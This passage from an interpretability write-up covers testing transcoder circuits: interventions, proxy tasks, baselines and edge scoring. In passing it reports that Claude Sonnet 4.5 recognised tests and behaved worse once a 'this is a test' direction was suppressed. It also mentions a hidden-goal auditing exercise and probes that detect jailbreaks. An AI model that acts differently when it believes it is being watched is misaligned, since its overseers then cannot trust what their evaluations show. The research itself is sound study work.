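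Lange and colleagues also steered the features in the model. Steering with a modest factor of −0.7 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". On a licence they had made up, the same steering moved the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing". Later parts of the model therefore respond to these directions even in text that it can't have memorised. Steering does not show how the model produces the directions.

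Lange and colleagues argue that a cross-layer transcoder could justifiably merge the verb features into an early feature for the licence only if the verb features never fired outside memorised text. Since they do fire elsewhere, merging them would hide a step the model uses in many contexts. One commenter found the case study less convincing because it might show only that this transcoder had missed one middle-layer feature. Lange replied that the omission is systematic, because the sparsity loss encourages it, and that more case studies were under way.

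Both responses assume that the cross-layer transcoder lacks the feature. The search covered the circuits for one prompt, so it could have missed a feature that the transcoder splits into several narrower ones, or a contribution that ends up in the error nodes. A stronger test would be to run the transcoder on the 20 lists and look for features that fire on them.

Lange and colleagues also allow that Gemma may instead produce the licence from a shallow lookup table, in which case the cross-layer graph is correct and the intermediate structure is an artifact of the per-layer transcoder. Olah's single-layer experiment showed that per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. Because the two graphs disagree, at least one is wrong or seriously incomplete, but comparing them can't establish which.

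Broader measurements do not clearly favour either design. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement models, then compared the effects. The directions of the effects matched about equally well for cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. One layer after the change, the per-layer version had the smaller error, but in the largest transcoders its errors grew slightly faster over the following layers. These results are averages over many changes, so they could hide a particular weakness such as skipped steps.

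### Whether a skipped step matters if the output is right

Some readers of the study questioned whether the Boolean result matters. One pointed out that a single MLP layer can compute the whole expression, so a one-layer solution that always gives the right answer might be good enough. Lange answered that no one-layer solution can be faithful here because the real circuit has two steps. In his view, the transcoder is meant to teach researchers how the model solved the task, and perfect reconstruction doesn't achieve that.

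Another commenter wanted to see inputs on which the transcoder and the model give very different outputs. The commenter thought faithfulness matters because it lets researchers predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. This is easy to test with the Boolean model because its formulas also work for numbers other than +1 and −1.

At (a, b, c, d) = (3, −1, 1, 1), for example, e = 3 − (−1) − 1 = 3, while f, g and h are 0. The final output is i = ReLU(3 − 1) = 2. The model gives a strong "true" even though c and d are equal, because a large enough difference in one pair can make up for the lack of a difference in the other. Someone who knew only the Boolean expression would not expect this. The test would compare the model's 2 with the output of each transcoder.

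Testing only one point could mislead. Consider a hand-made lookup table whose features for the four true combinations are

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3)

ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

The features' sum equals i on all 16 ordinary inputs. At (3, −1, 1, 1), the first two features are each 1 and the others are 0, so the table gives 2, which matches the model only by coincidence. At (2, −1, 1, 1), the model gives 1 and the table gives 0. A transcoder that copied the five neurons would match the model at both points. The study does not report testing the trained transcoders on inputs like these, so how far they diverge from the model on new inputs is unknown.

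Lange liked the idea and thought it might also work for real language models. He connected it to cross-layer transcoders' failure on memorised sequences, which he and his colleagues could not explain. These sequences should be the easiest for a transcoder that tends to build lookup tables, so the failure fits poorly with the simplest version of their theory, unless the sequences were too rare in the transcoder's training data.

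However, he disagreed that faithfulness is the same as giving correct outputs on new inputs. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same output for every input but have different circuits. The commenter did not dispute the definition but replied that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

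A researcher may also want to use a circuit to change the model, and then the intermediate steps matter even on ordinary inputs. Suppose the researcher sets e to zero in the Boolean model at (1, −1, −1, 1). The second neuron then computes ReLU(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 0, and the answer changes from true to false. The lookup-table circuit has no edge from e to i, so it predicts that the answer will stay true.

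## Testing a circuit by intervening in the original model

An attribution graph implies testable predictions about the original model. A feature's label implies which text will activate the feature, and an edge implies what will change if a researcher alters the feature it starts from. Labels take the least work to test, and researchers test them first because an intervention on a feature is hard to interpret if nobody knows what the feature responds to.

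### Testing the label

Reviews that contain only a director's name, or only discussion of film-making craft, can show that the feature's label, "director's name", is wrong. Adding a review that contains both can show whether the feature fires only when the two occur together. If it does, the label is too broad, and readers would wrongly expect the circuit to apply to every review that names a director.

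Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use a language model to write such test prompts, typically four or five per graph. These keep the form of the original prompt but vary its concepts. On "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one cross-layer feature for Gemma 2 2B fires on "is" with a strength of 3.6, so from this prompt alone it could appear to detect that word. On the test prompts, it also fires on "as" and "the", and it is strongest, at about 63, on a "the" just before "capital".

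Birardi and Paulo conclude that the feature promotes the word "capital". This label may need another test, because the feature also reached 26.3 on an "is" just before "Austin", so it might respond to capital cities more generally. A sentence about a company raising capital would help to separate the two explanations, since it contains the word but doesn't mention a capital city.

### Steering a feature that writes to many layers

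To test an edge, a researcher changes a feature's strength in the original model and records what happens in later layers and in the output. This is simple with a per-layer transcoder. To change the strength from a to a′, the researcher adds

(a′ − a) · d

to the real MLP layer's output, where d is the feature's decoder vector. The rest of the output stays in place, including whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Ablation sets a′ to 0. Steering with a factor of −1 sets a′ to −a, which changes the output by twice as much as ablation.

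A cross-layer feature has a decoder vector for each layer it writes to, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that applying all these changes as the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose layer 1 writes 1 along some direction, and layers 2 and 3 each write as much as they find there. Layer 2 finds 1 and writes 1, then layer 3 finds 2 and writes 2. A cross-layer transcoder can represent all of this with one layer-1 feature that writes 1, 1 and 2. If the researcher subtracts these amounts during the run, layers 2 and 3 also respond to the earlier subtractions:

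| | Normal run | Subtracting at every layer | Constrained patching of layers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 writes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 writes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Layer 3 writes | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | −4 | 0 |

Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching to avoid this. They choose a range of layers and take the MLP outputs from an ordinary run. They change the feature's contribution to each output in the range, then hold those outputs at the new values. Later layers run as usual and respond to the change. Attention patterns stay frozen throughout, as in the graph.

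The range has to stop early enough that some layers can still respond. If it covered all three layers in the example, the total would be 0 whatever made layer 3 write its 2. If it covers only layers 1 and 2, the feature can fail the test. When layer 3 responds to something else, it still writes 2, which shows that the feature's link to layer 3 is an artefact.

The best end layer for the range depends on the circuit. In the acronym graph, features for "Analytics" raise "DAG" mainly through other features in layers 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off as the range approached layer 13, and to shrink once the range covered the layers that pass the effect on. For most of their experiments, they tried several end layers and used the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a feature matters at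 all, but the reported effects are best cases, so a range chosen in advance would give stronger evidence.

Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which recalculates the transcoder's features inside the range so that one changed feature can change others. This captures more of the knock-on effects, but only those the transcoder produces. Errors also build up as features are repeatedly encoded and decoded, so they prefer constrained patching for checking a graph.

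### Which predictions can fail

Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C raising the probability of a word. With attention frozen, A's direct effect on B is linear, so changing A is almost certain to change B as predicted, and guaranteed to if the patching range ends at B's layer. Whether C and the output then change depends on the original model's layers. The circuit loses support if B changes but C or the output does not.

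*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) treats the effect on the output as the most important evidence, because the output is easy to interpret and the patching method cannot force it to match the prediction. If the intervention does not have the predicted effect, the predicted mechanism may still exist but be outweighed by others that the graph missed.

A circuit should also predict what an intervention will leave unchanged. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the last-digit path shut down and the size path stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 in 59 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered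 91. The two paths seem to be separate, but the account of how the last-digit path works is at best incomplete.

These experiments often need unnaturally strong steering. Ameisen and colleagues found that setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so they used negative multiples of the original strength. Suppressing the feature for "say _A" in the acronym graph had only a minor effect at a factor of −1 but a visible one at −5. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. They may be right, but strong steering can also put the model into a state it never reaches on real text. Applying the same factor to unrelated features would show how much of the effect comes from strong steering in general.

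### How closely the predictions match

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well graphs agreed with interventions on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph and compared its predicted influence on later features with the actual change in them. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the predicted and actual effects had the same ranking. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence but no actual effect, or the reverse.

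This correlation is encouraging but is a lenient test of the circuit. The comparison ignored signs, so a feature that raised another when it should have lowered it would still count as a match. Each patch also covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so some of the agreement on nearby features was almost guaranteed.

Disturbing the original model and the local replacement model in the same way produced changes with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If the two changes have the same length, their relative squared error is 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, so the published figures are consistent with the replacement model getting the size of the change roughly right and its direction partly wrong.

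The differences grow quickly over later layers, especially the differences in magnitude. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization divisors cause this, because the original model can rescale its residual stream after a disturbance but the replacement model can't. They judge the predictions to be reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later. The distant effects that a circuit predicts therefore need to be tested separately rather than inferred from average agreement.

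### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both. In the two-step process, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both paths lead to "say Austin".

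The features were labelled and grouped before any interventions were run, so the groups could not be adjusted to fit the results. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to give completions that were not capitals.

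The researchers then replaced the intermediate state, "Texas", with "California". They found a group of "California" features by tracing the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the suppression results, because damaging a model can produce many wrong answers but is unlikely to produce the capital of the state they had chosen. If the model had still answered "Austin", the "Texas" features would have looked irrelevant to its answer.

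The swap shows that later layers can use a representation of a state to find its capital. It doesn't measure how much that route usually contributes to the answer, because the memorised link may also contribute and the researchers steered the "Texas" features below zero. Setting those features to zero and measuring how much the probability of "Austin" falls would give a better estimate, although a backup route could still compensate.

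Birardi and Paulo ran similar swaps on Gemma 2 2B for all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states, letting attention respond to the change. They compared steering the labelled features with two controls. In one, they steered the same number of randomly chosen features in each layer. In the other, they steered the features with the most influence in the graph.

| Question | Labelled features | Random features | High-influence features |
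|---|---|---|---|
| State capital | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The percentages are the shares of swaps that produced the intended answer. They show that the labelled features have a much larger effect than any disturbance of similar size, though far less reliably for paintings than for capitals. They are weaker evidence for the two-step route, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital features for each pair and counted the best result. Some combinations included features for the answer itself. Only the swaps limited to the state features test the middle step, since activating "Sacramento" features could produce "Sacramento" without any step through California.

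### Breaking the handoff between two layers

Steering an early feature can't reveal that a graph omits an intermediate step, because the later features change as predicted whether or not the step is missing from the graph. Ablating a neuron in the later layer is not enough either, because the output may depend on that neuron whether the layers work in parallel or in sequence.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* recommends ablating the interaction between the two layers by removing the earlier layer's output from the later MLP layer's input but leaving it in the residual stream for everything else. The behaviour should survive if both layers build up the same feature independently, and fail if the later layer needs an intermediate result from the earlier one.

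A third possibility is that the later layer reads the feature and amplifies it. Cutting the connection would then weaken the behaviour without removing it, so the size of the drop matters:

| What the later layer does | Its output after the cut | The model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the same feature independently | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Amplifies the feature | Falls | Weaker, because the earlier layer's part remains |
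| Computes something new | Falls or changes | Fails |

The result in the last row would count against a graph that shows only one step. Lange and colleagues demonstrated the test only in their Boolean model, where every value has its own direction. In a language model, features share directions, so removing one feature's direction from a layer's input will also disturb other features. A researcher would therefore need to remove random directions of the same size for comparison. Attention may also carry the intermediate result by another route.

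A related test destroys an early stage and restores a later one. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a write-up of preliminary experiments on sparse autoencoders, applied it to Gemma 2 2B. The model had to choose a verb that agreed with the subject of a phrase, such as "girl" in "The girl that the assistants hate". The researchers suspected that the autoencoders' errors contained unfinished versions of a "plural subject" feature that appears at layer 18.

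Replacing most of the errors at the last word with their averages reduced performance to 0.13, on a scale where 1 matches the full model. Restoring that one feature had no effect, though it should have repaired the damage if the errors mattered only because they helped to build it. Restoring 25 features at layer 18 raised the score to about 0.6, and restoring as few as three features from layers 16 to 21 repaired the damage completely.

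The failed restoration ruled out the simplest hypothesis. The successful ones are harder to interpret because several features might be built up across layers, or the errors might contain ordinary intermediate features that the autoencoders had missed. The average score can also mislead. One circuit of about 1,000 nodes worked well on about half of the prompts where the model was confident and failed almost completely on the rest.

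### When a feature counts as a plan

Some labels make claims about the future. Suppose a feature for "accountant" is active before a model has written the word. The model might be planning to write it, or the feature might only reflect the topic. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions that such a feature must meet before they call it a plan:

- Forward planning: the feature causes the model to output a particular word or concept later than the next token.
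- Backward planning: the feature also causes the model to write a context that leads up to that word.

For example, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" at the "Texas" token, and ablating this representation might stop the model from outputting "Austin". That representation would meet only the forward condition, because the model can predict "is" without it.

Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders, so they didn't test cross-layer features directly. They traced circuits in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, a model had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". The correct choice depends on the noun that comes next. All the models were right on over 80% of the examples that needed "a". Only the largest reached that level for "an", and the two smallest always chose "a".

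Ablating the features for the planned noun made correct "an" answers less likely. Multiplying those features by five greatly raised the probability of "an" where a model had wrongly chosen "a". Neither change had much effect on examples that needed "a", which the models tend to choose anyway. Multiplying random features did not help.

The "accountant" feature might have directly made "an" more likely, without any planning mechanism. To check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while freezing all the other features. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the noun features hurt as often as it helped. The noun features therefore seem to work partly through other features, including ones that promote "a" or "an", which matches the circuit.

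The results for rhyming couplets were mostly negative. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for that line's rhyme and activated rhyme features from another couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters met the forward condition, switching to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. For comparison, the largest model ordinarily rhymed correctly about 60% of the time.

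To test the backward condition, they removed the last word from both the line the model had written under steering and the original line, then asked the steered model to complete each one. If the model had written the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have been more likely to produce that rhyme from the steered line than from the original. It was about equally likely to produce it from either. Without the backward condition, the successful steering could have been mistaken for evidence of a plan.

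Lindsey and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in Haiku. In a couplet that ended in "rabbit", features for that word were active at the line break before the second line. Steering these features at the line break changed the final word, while the same steering at other positions had no effect. They found such features in only about half the poems they studied. They could not tell whether the model had not planned in the other poems or the transcoder had missed the features.

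### When an intervention misleads

Ablation can appear to confirm an edge that is a transcoder artefact. In the film-review example, the MLP layer writes +1 because of words like "superb", while the transcoder's name feature predicts 0.8 of that output. Ablating the feature subtracts 0.8 from the real output, which leaves 0.2 and makes "positive" less likely. This makes the model appear to depend on the director's name, although the model doesn't use the name.

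The subtraction would have the same effect no matter what activated the feature. A researcher should therefore compare each ablation with an edit that removes the feature's supposed cause, here the name. If ablation changes the original model's output and the edit doesn't, the output depends on the feature's direction but not on the name.

For the same reason, steering can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use, as it may have done with the verb features for software licences. Evidence that the model normally uses the route is stronger if the effect appears at activation strengths that occur on real text, and if changing the prompt changes the feature's activation and the output together.

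Conversely, an ablation can miss a route the model uses if a backup route produces the same output. Suppose either a director's name or a superlative is enough to make a model call a review positive. If a review contains both, ablating either route alone may change nothing, although the model uses both. Ablating them together would reveal their role. Other components can also become active after an ablation and compensate for it, which is called self-repair. A null result is therefore evidence against an edge only after the researcher has looked for other routes that could produce the same output.

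## What makes a proxy task a fair test

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind's interpretability team, December 2025) defines a proxy task as an objective task that gives empirical feedback and tracks progress towards a real goal. Researchers can rarely study the real goal directly, because it usually concerns future models. The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would make researchers believe they had moved closer to the real goal. If it wouldn't, they should choose another task.

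One of the team's examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, mainly because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The real goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The result would be misleading if the subtraction itself caused the bad behaviour. The team doubts that it did, but recommends checking.

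Researchers who trace a circuit in a large model want to know whether the graph shows the steps the model takes. Low reconstruction error is a poor proxy for this, since a transcoder can reach zero error by memorising data or skipping steps. A better proxy task is to trace a circuit in a model whose steps are already known and compare the circuit with those steps.

### Why the team stopped relying on reconstruction scores

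Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the team could not say how low the error had to be, or what a lower error would let anyone do. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year.

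Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues learned more from a task with checkable answers, in which they trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They tested the classifiers on new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They expected a classifier that read only a few autoencoder features to ignore incidental patterns in its training data and therefore perform better on unfamiliar prompts.

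A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the whole activation vector, was nearly perfect even on new prompts. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts.

Sam Marks, who had worked on the auditing exercise with a hidden goal, thought this task was a poor test of autoencoders. Even a perfect decomposition of the activations might not produce a better classifier, because the experiment also assumes that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. He would accept a test in which people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones the classifier may use. His objection seems right, and it applies to transcoders too, because a circuit that fails to improve a classifier may still be faithful. Smith and colleagues say the probing result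 alone would not have changed their priorities, and they also cite failures on other tasks.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tests reconstruction scores on artificial activations whose true features are known. The activations combine 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. Some features are common and others very rare. Four kinds of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, while the fourth recovered 43%. From the reconstruction scores alone, one could not tell how many features the autoencoders had missed or which one had recovered the most.

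Researchers still compare transcoders with scores of this kind. Zhuo and colleagues ranked theirs by replacement and completeness scores, but nobody knows the right circuit for any of their prompts, so the ranking can't establish which transcoder is most faithful.

### The dispute over proxy tasks

Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. He compares less ambitious methods to debugging a program with print statements, which each reveal a little but can add up to a misleading picture. A proper debugger exposes wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones. Researchers can't tell from a good score on today's models when a method is about to stop working, but they have a better chance of noticing if they know why it works.

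Gao argues that the pursuit of full understanding does have its own feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with the ones its written explanation predicts, then measure how much worse the model performs. They can test a circuit with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that should be interchangeable if the circuit is right. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. He cites his own group's work, which OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls a very ambitious bet. The group trained new models to be easier to interpret and found small circuits that were sufficient for simple behaviours.

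One commenter replied to Gao that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that a less complete understanding would be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic approach.

Others object to choosing research by its expected use. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) gives the example of Galileo, who turned his telescope to the sky when its practical use was spotting ships. Google DeepMind's team agrees that curiosity should drive part of the field, but wants more pragmatism because it thinks researchers already do more curiosity-driven work than its value justifies.

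Another criticism is that a metric can improve without anyone understanding the model better. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh distinguishes between judging research by whether it teaches us something real about the model and judging it by whether it improves a chosen measure. Methods that look inside a model take more resources than methods that don't. If researchers have to beat the less demanding methods to continue, they will keep whatever improves the measure and abandon work that only teaches them something. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly sympathetic review, adds Goodhart's law: the harder people optimise a measure, the less it tracks what they wanted. Google DeepMind similarly warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now", yet miss real deception.

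These criticisms apply strongly to tasks that reward an outcome. For example, if the task is to stop a review classifier from relying on directors' names, a researcher can score well by deleting the names from every review, without learning anything about the circuit. The criticisms apply less when the score measures agreement with a known mechanism, because a higher score then requires a more accurate account of the model.

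Google DeepMind's team counts both such tasks and predicting what an intervention will do as proxy tasks. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which tries to combine the two positions, also suggests predicting the results of interventions, but as a way to train AI assistants to interpret models. Both sides could therefore accept the same test of a circuit while disagreeing about how much effort faithful circuits deserve. The test's design still matters because Goodhart's law applies to it.

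### Choosing the cases

The researcher who sets the task should write down the right answer before anyone reads the graph, because a graph with dozens of nodes can be interpreted in many ways and it is easy to find an interpretation that fits. The answer should list the edges that must be present and those that must be absent. The researcher should also fix the rules for pruning and labelling in advance. Someone who doesn't know the answer should then read the graph.

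Planting a correlation in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model learned it, so the researcher has to confirm this by changing the input. Researchers can also sometimes find the answer in the training data without studying the model. Google DeepMind notes that in the hidden-goal exercise, researchers received a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Similarly, someone who has the film reviews could discover the director correlation by counting words.

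The test also needs models that don't use the correlation. If every model in the test relies on the director's name, a tool that always reports a shortcut gets full marks. Varying the transcoder's training text separately from the model gives four cases:

| Name predicts sentiment in the transcoder's text | Model uses the name | A strong edge from name to "positive" is |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct |
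| Yes | No | An artefact or a wrong label |
| No | Yes | Correct |
| No | No | An error with some other cause |

If the edge appears whenever the text contains the correlation, whether or not the model uses the name, the transcoder is reproducing the correlation in its text. A test without the second row would miss this fault, which is the most important one here.

Each case must include some inputs on which the true mechanism and the spurious one give different outputs. Suppose 100 reviews name the director, 90 of them are positive, and a model classifies them all correctly from their evaluative words. A false circuit that uses only the name predicts "positive" every time, so it agrees with the model on 90% of the reviews. Agreement falls to 50% if half the reviews are negative, and to zero on the negative reviews alone.

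When a transcoder skips an intermediate step that the model computes, its mechanism and the model's may give the same output on every ordinary input. The test then needs an intervention, such as setting the intermediate value to zero, for which the two mechanisms imply different results.

### Baselines

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that autoencoders seemed promising at first for identifying spurious correlations, but simple methods without them did similarly well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which good results vanished once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. Marks concludes from such cases that the task was easier than it looked, so success on it was weaker evidence for the tool, and that tasks that require looking inside the model are rarer than people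 had thought.

A linear probe is a useful baseline for the film-review task because it can detect information that the model doesn't use. If both classifiers represent the director's name, a probe will detect it in both but won't show which one relies on it. The task would not require a circuit if a probe alone could distinguish the classifiers.

Deleting the name is enough to tell them apart, without looking inside the model. But the researcher has already used that edit to establish the right answer, so the circuit doesn't have to outperform it. The circuit has to show the route by which the name affects the output, and should be scored on that.

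Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model and text help locate the cause of a false edge. If the edge also appears in their circuits, the cross-layer decoders are probably not the only cause. If it doesn't, the researcher should check that the two designs had similar training budgets before attributing the edge to the decoders.

A control with random features shows how much of a result any disturbance would produce, as it did for the swaps between US states. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* draws its random features from outside every labelled group. These may also activate more weakly on the prompt than the features being tested, so a stricter control would match the activation strengths too.

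Korznikov and colleagues went further and trained autoencoders with partly random components. One version froze the decoder vectors at their random starting values, another froze the encoder at its own, and a third let each decoder vector move only while its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above. These baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and in targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's features. The third version still allows some learning, though, because at a similarity of 0.8, up to 36% of a vector's squared length can lie in a direction learned during training.

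Researchers can also randomise the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can get interpretability scores close to those for a trained model. The same check would work for circuits. If people find graphs from an untrained model as convincing as those from a trained one, a convincing graph is not evidence of a real mechanism.

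### Scoring the edges

Suppose the known circuit has 40 edges among 1,000 candidates, and the traced graph has 50 edges, 30 of them correct. Precision is the share of the graph's edges that are correct, 30/50 = 60%. Recall is the share of the true edges that the graph found, 30/40 = 75%. Fifty edges chosen at random would include about 50 × 40/1,000 = 2 true ones.

| | Edges shown | Right | Precision | Recall | Accuracy over all 1,000 |
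|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traced graph | 50 | 30 | 60% | 75% | 97% |
| Random edges | 50 | About 2 | 4% | 5% | 91% |
| Empty graph | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% | 96% |

Accuracy is nearly useless for scoring a graph because most candidate edges are absent from the true circuit. If only 40 of 1,000 candidates are true edges, an empty graph is 96% accurate. The random baseline also depends on which edges the researcher counts as candidates. Picking 50 of the 1,000 at random would find about 2 true edges. But if only 200 of the edges connect features that are active on the prompt, and all 40 true edges are among them, picking 50 of those 200 would find about 10. The second baseline is fairer because a graph never includes inactive features.

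Pruning trades recall for precision. If the researcher keeps only the 25 strongest edges and 20 are right, precision rises to 80% and recall falls to 50%. Reporting precision and recall at several thresholds prevents anyone from choosing the most favorable threshold after seeing the results.

A graph's score also depends on the unit of scoring. Suppose the model uses A to compute B and then B to compute C, but the graph has edges from A to B and from A to C. Scoring the edges gives the graph 50% precision and 50% recall. Scoring which components affect C gives it credit for A but penalizes it for omitting B. Scoring only whether A affects C gives it full marks, even though it omits B's role in computing C.

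### How many cases

If a method detects 18 of 20 planted shortcuts, its detection rate is 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could be much lower. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for a rate p measured on n cases:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 18 of 20, the interval runs from roughly 70% to 97%. For 180 of 200, it runs from about 85% to 93%.

A proxy task needs to test models without the shortcut as carefully as models with it. A method that raises no false alarms on 20 models without the shortcut could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 16%. Suppose 5 of every 100 models have a shortcut and the method detects 90% of them. At a false-alarm rate of 16%, it would correctly flag 4.5 models per 100 and wrongly flag 15.2, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. At a rate of 1%, more than four in five would be correct.

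These calculations assume independent cases. Results from twenty prompts run through one transcoder all depend on the same training run, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform with another transcoder. The researcher should train several transcoders with different random starting weights, preferably on different models.

Comparisons with baselines also need enough cases. Suppose a cross-layer transcoder detects 18 of 20 shortcuts and a per-layer one detects 15 of the same 20. If only the cross-layer transcoder detected four of them and only the per-layer one detected another, the two disagreed on just five shortcuts. Two equally good methods would split five disagreements at least this unevenly 37.5% of the time.

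### From a small model to a large one

A task with a known mechanism usually requires a small or specially built model. Google DeepMind's team is wary of toy models, of GPT-2 small and of models trained to show a particular behaviour, because researchers can end up studying quirks that don't generalise. The team still sees value in some of this work, including the hidden-goal exercise, but wants a convincing link to the research's real goal.

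For circuits, success on a small known task shows that the method can work, but not how often it works in a large model, which has more layers, more features sharing the transcoder's limited capacity, and outputs that may depend on many weak cues.

If a transcoder produces a false circuit on a small task while its reconstruction and replacement scores look good, those scores can't rule out the same fault in a large model. The fault can go unnoticed wherever nobody knows the right circuit. How often this happens in language models is unknown, since a lookup table that fits a small Boolean model may need far too many features in a language model.

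Researchers can narrow the gap by repeating a task on models of increasing size, training the transcoder the same way each time, and checking whether the score falls. They should also vary how strong and how obvious the planted correlation is, because a method that finds only blatant shortcuts adds little to what researchers could already see. If they use the results to improve the transcoder, they need to hold out some planted correlations until the end. Otherwise a rising score may only mean that the transcoder has improved on those particular tasks.

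## Proxy tasks whose mechanism is known

A researcher can compare a traced circuit with a known mechanism step by step only if someone built the steps into the model, as Lange and colleagues did with their Boolean model, or found them in earlier experiments without a transcoder. A model trained on ordinary text is the more realistic test, but even careful experiments usually leave part of its mechanism unexplained.

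### How GPT-2 small chooses a later year

The main test of this kind for cross-layer transcoders uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 small has to continue with two digits, which should be above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, scored the model with

D = Σ_{y>YY} p_y − Σ_{y≤YY} p_y

Here YY is the last two digits of the start year, and p_y is the probability the model gives to the end year y. D is 1 if all the probability goes to years after the start year and −1 if it all goes to the start year or earlier years. D averaged 0.817 over 10,000 sentences.

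The researchers located the mechanism with path patching. They paired each sentence with a copy whose start year was changed to end in 01. They then gave one connection, such as the one from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, the value it would have for the copy, while other connections kept their values from the original sentence. Nearly every year comes after 01, so a connection that normally helps to rule out early years stops doing so, and D falls.

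GPT-2's twelve layers are numbered from 0 to 11, and "MLP 10" is short for the MLP layer in layer 10. Hanna and colleagues found these steps:

1. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 copy the start year to the last position.
2. MLP 8 acts mainly on the MLP layers after it. Patching its direct connection to the output lowers performance by 14%, while patching its routes through later MLP layers lowers it by 39%.
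3. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years after the start year. MLP 11 does the same for roughly the first 50 of them.

When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, D was 0.727, nearly 90% of the original score. Reversing the two inputs lowered D to −0.366. The circuit is therefore nearly sufficient for the task, and the rest of the model can't do the task without it.

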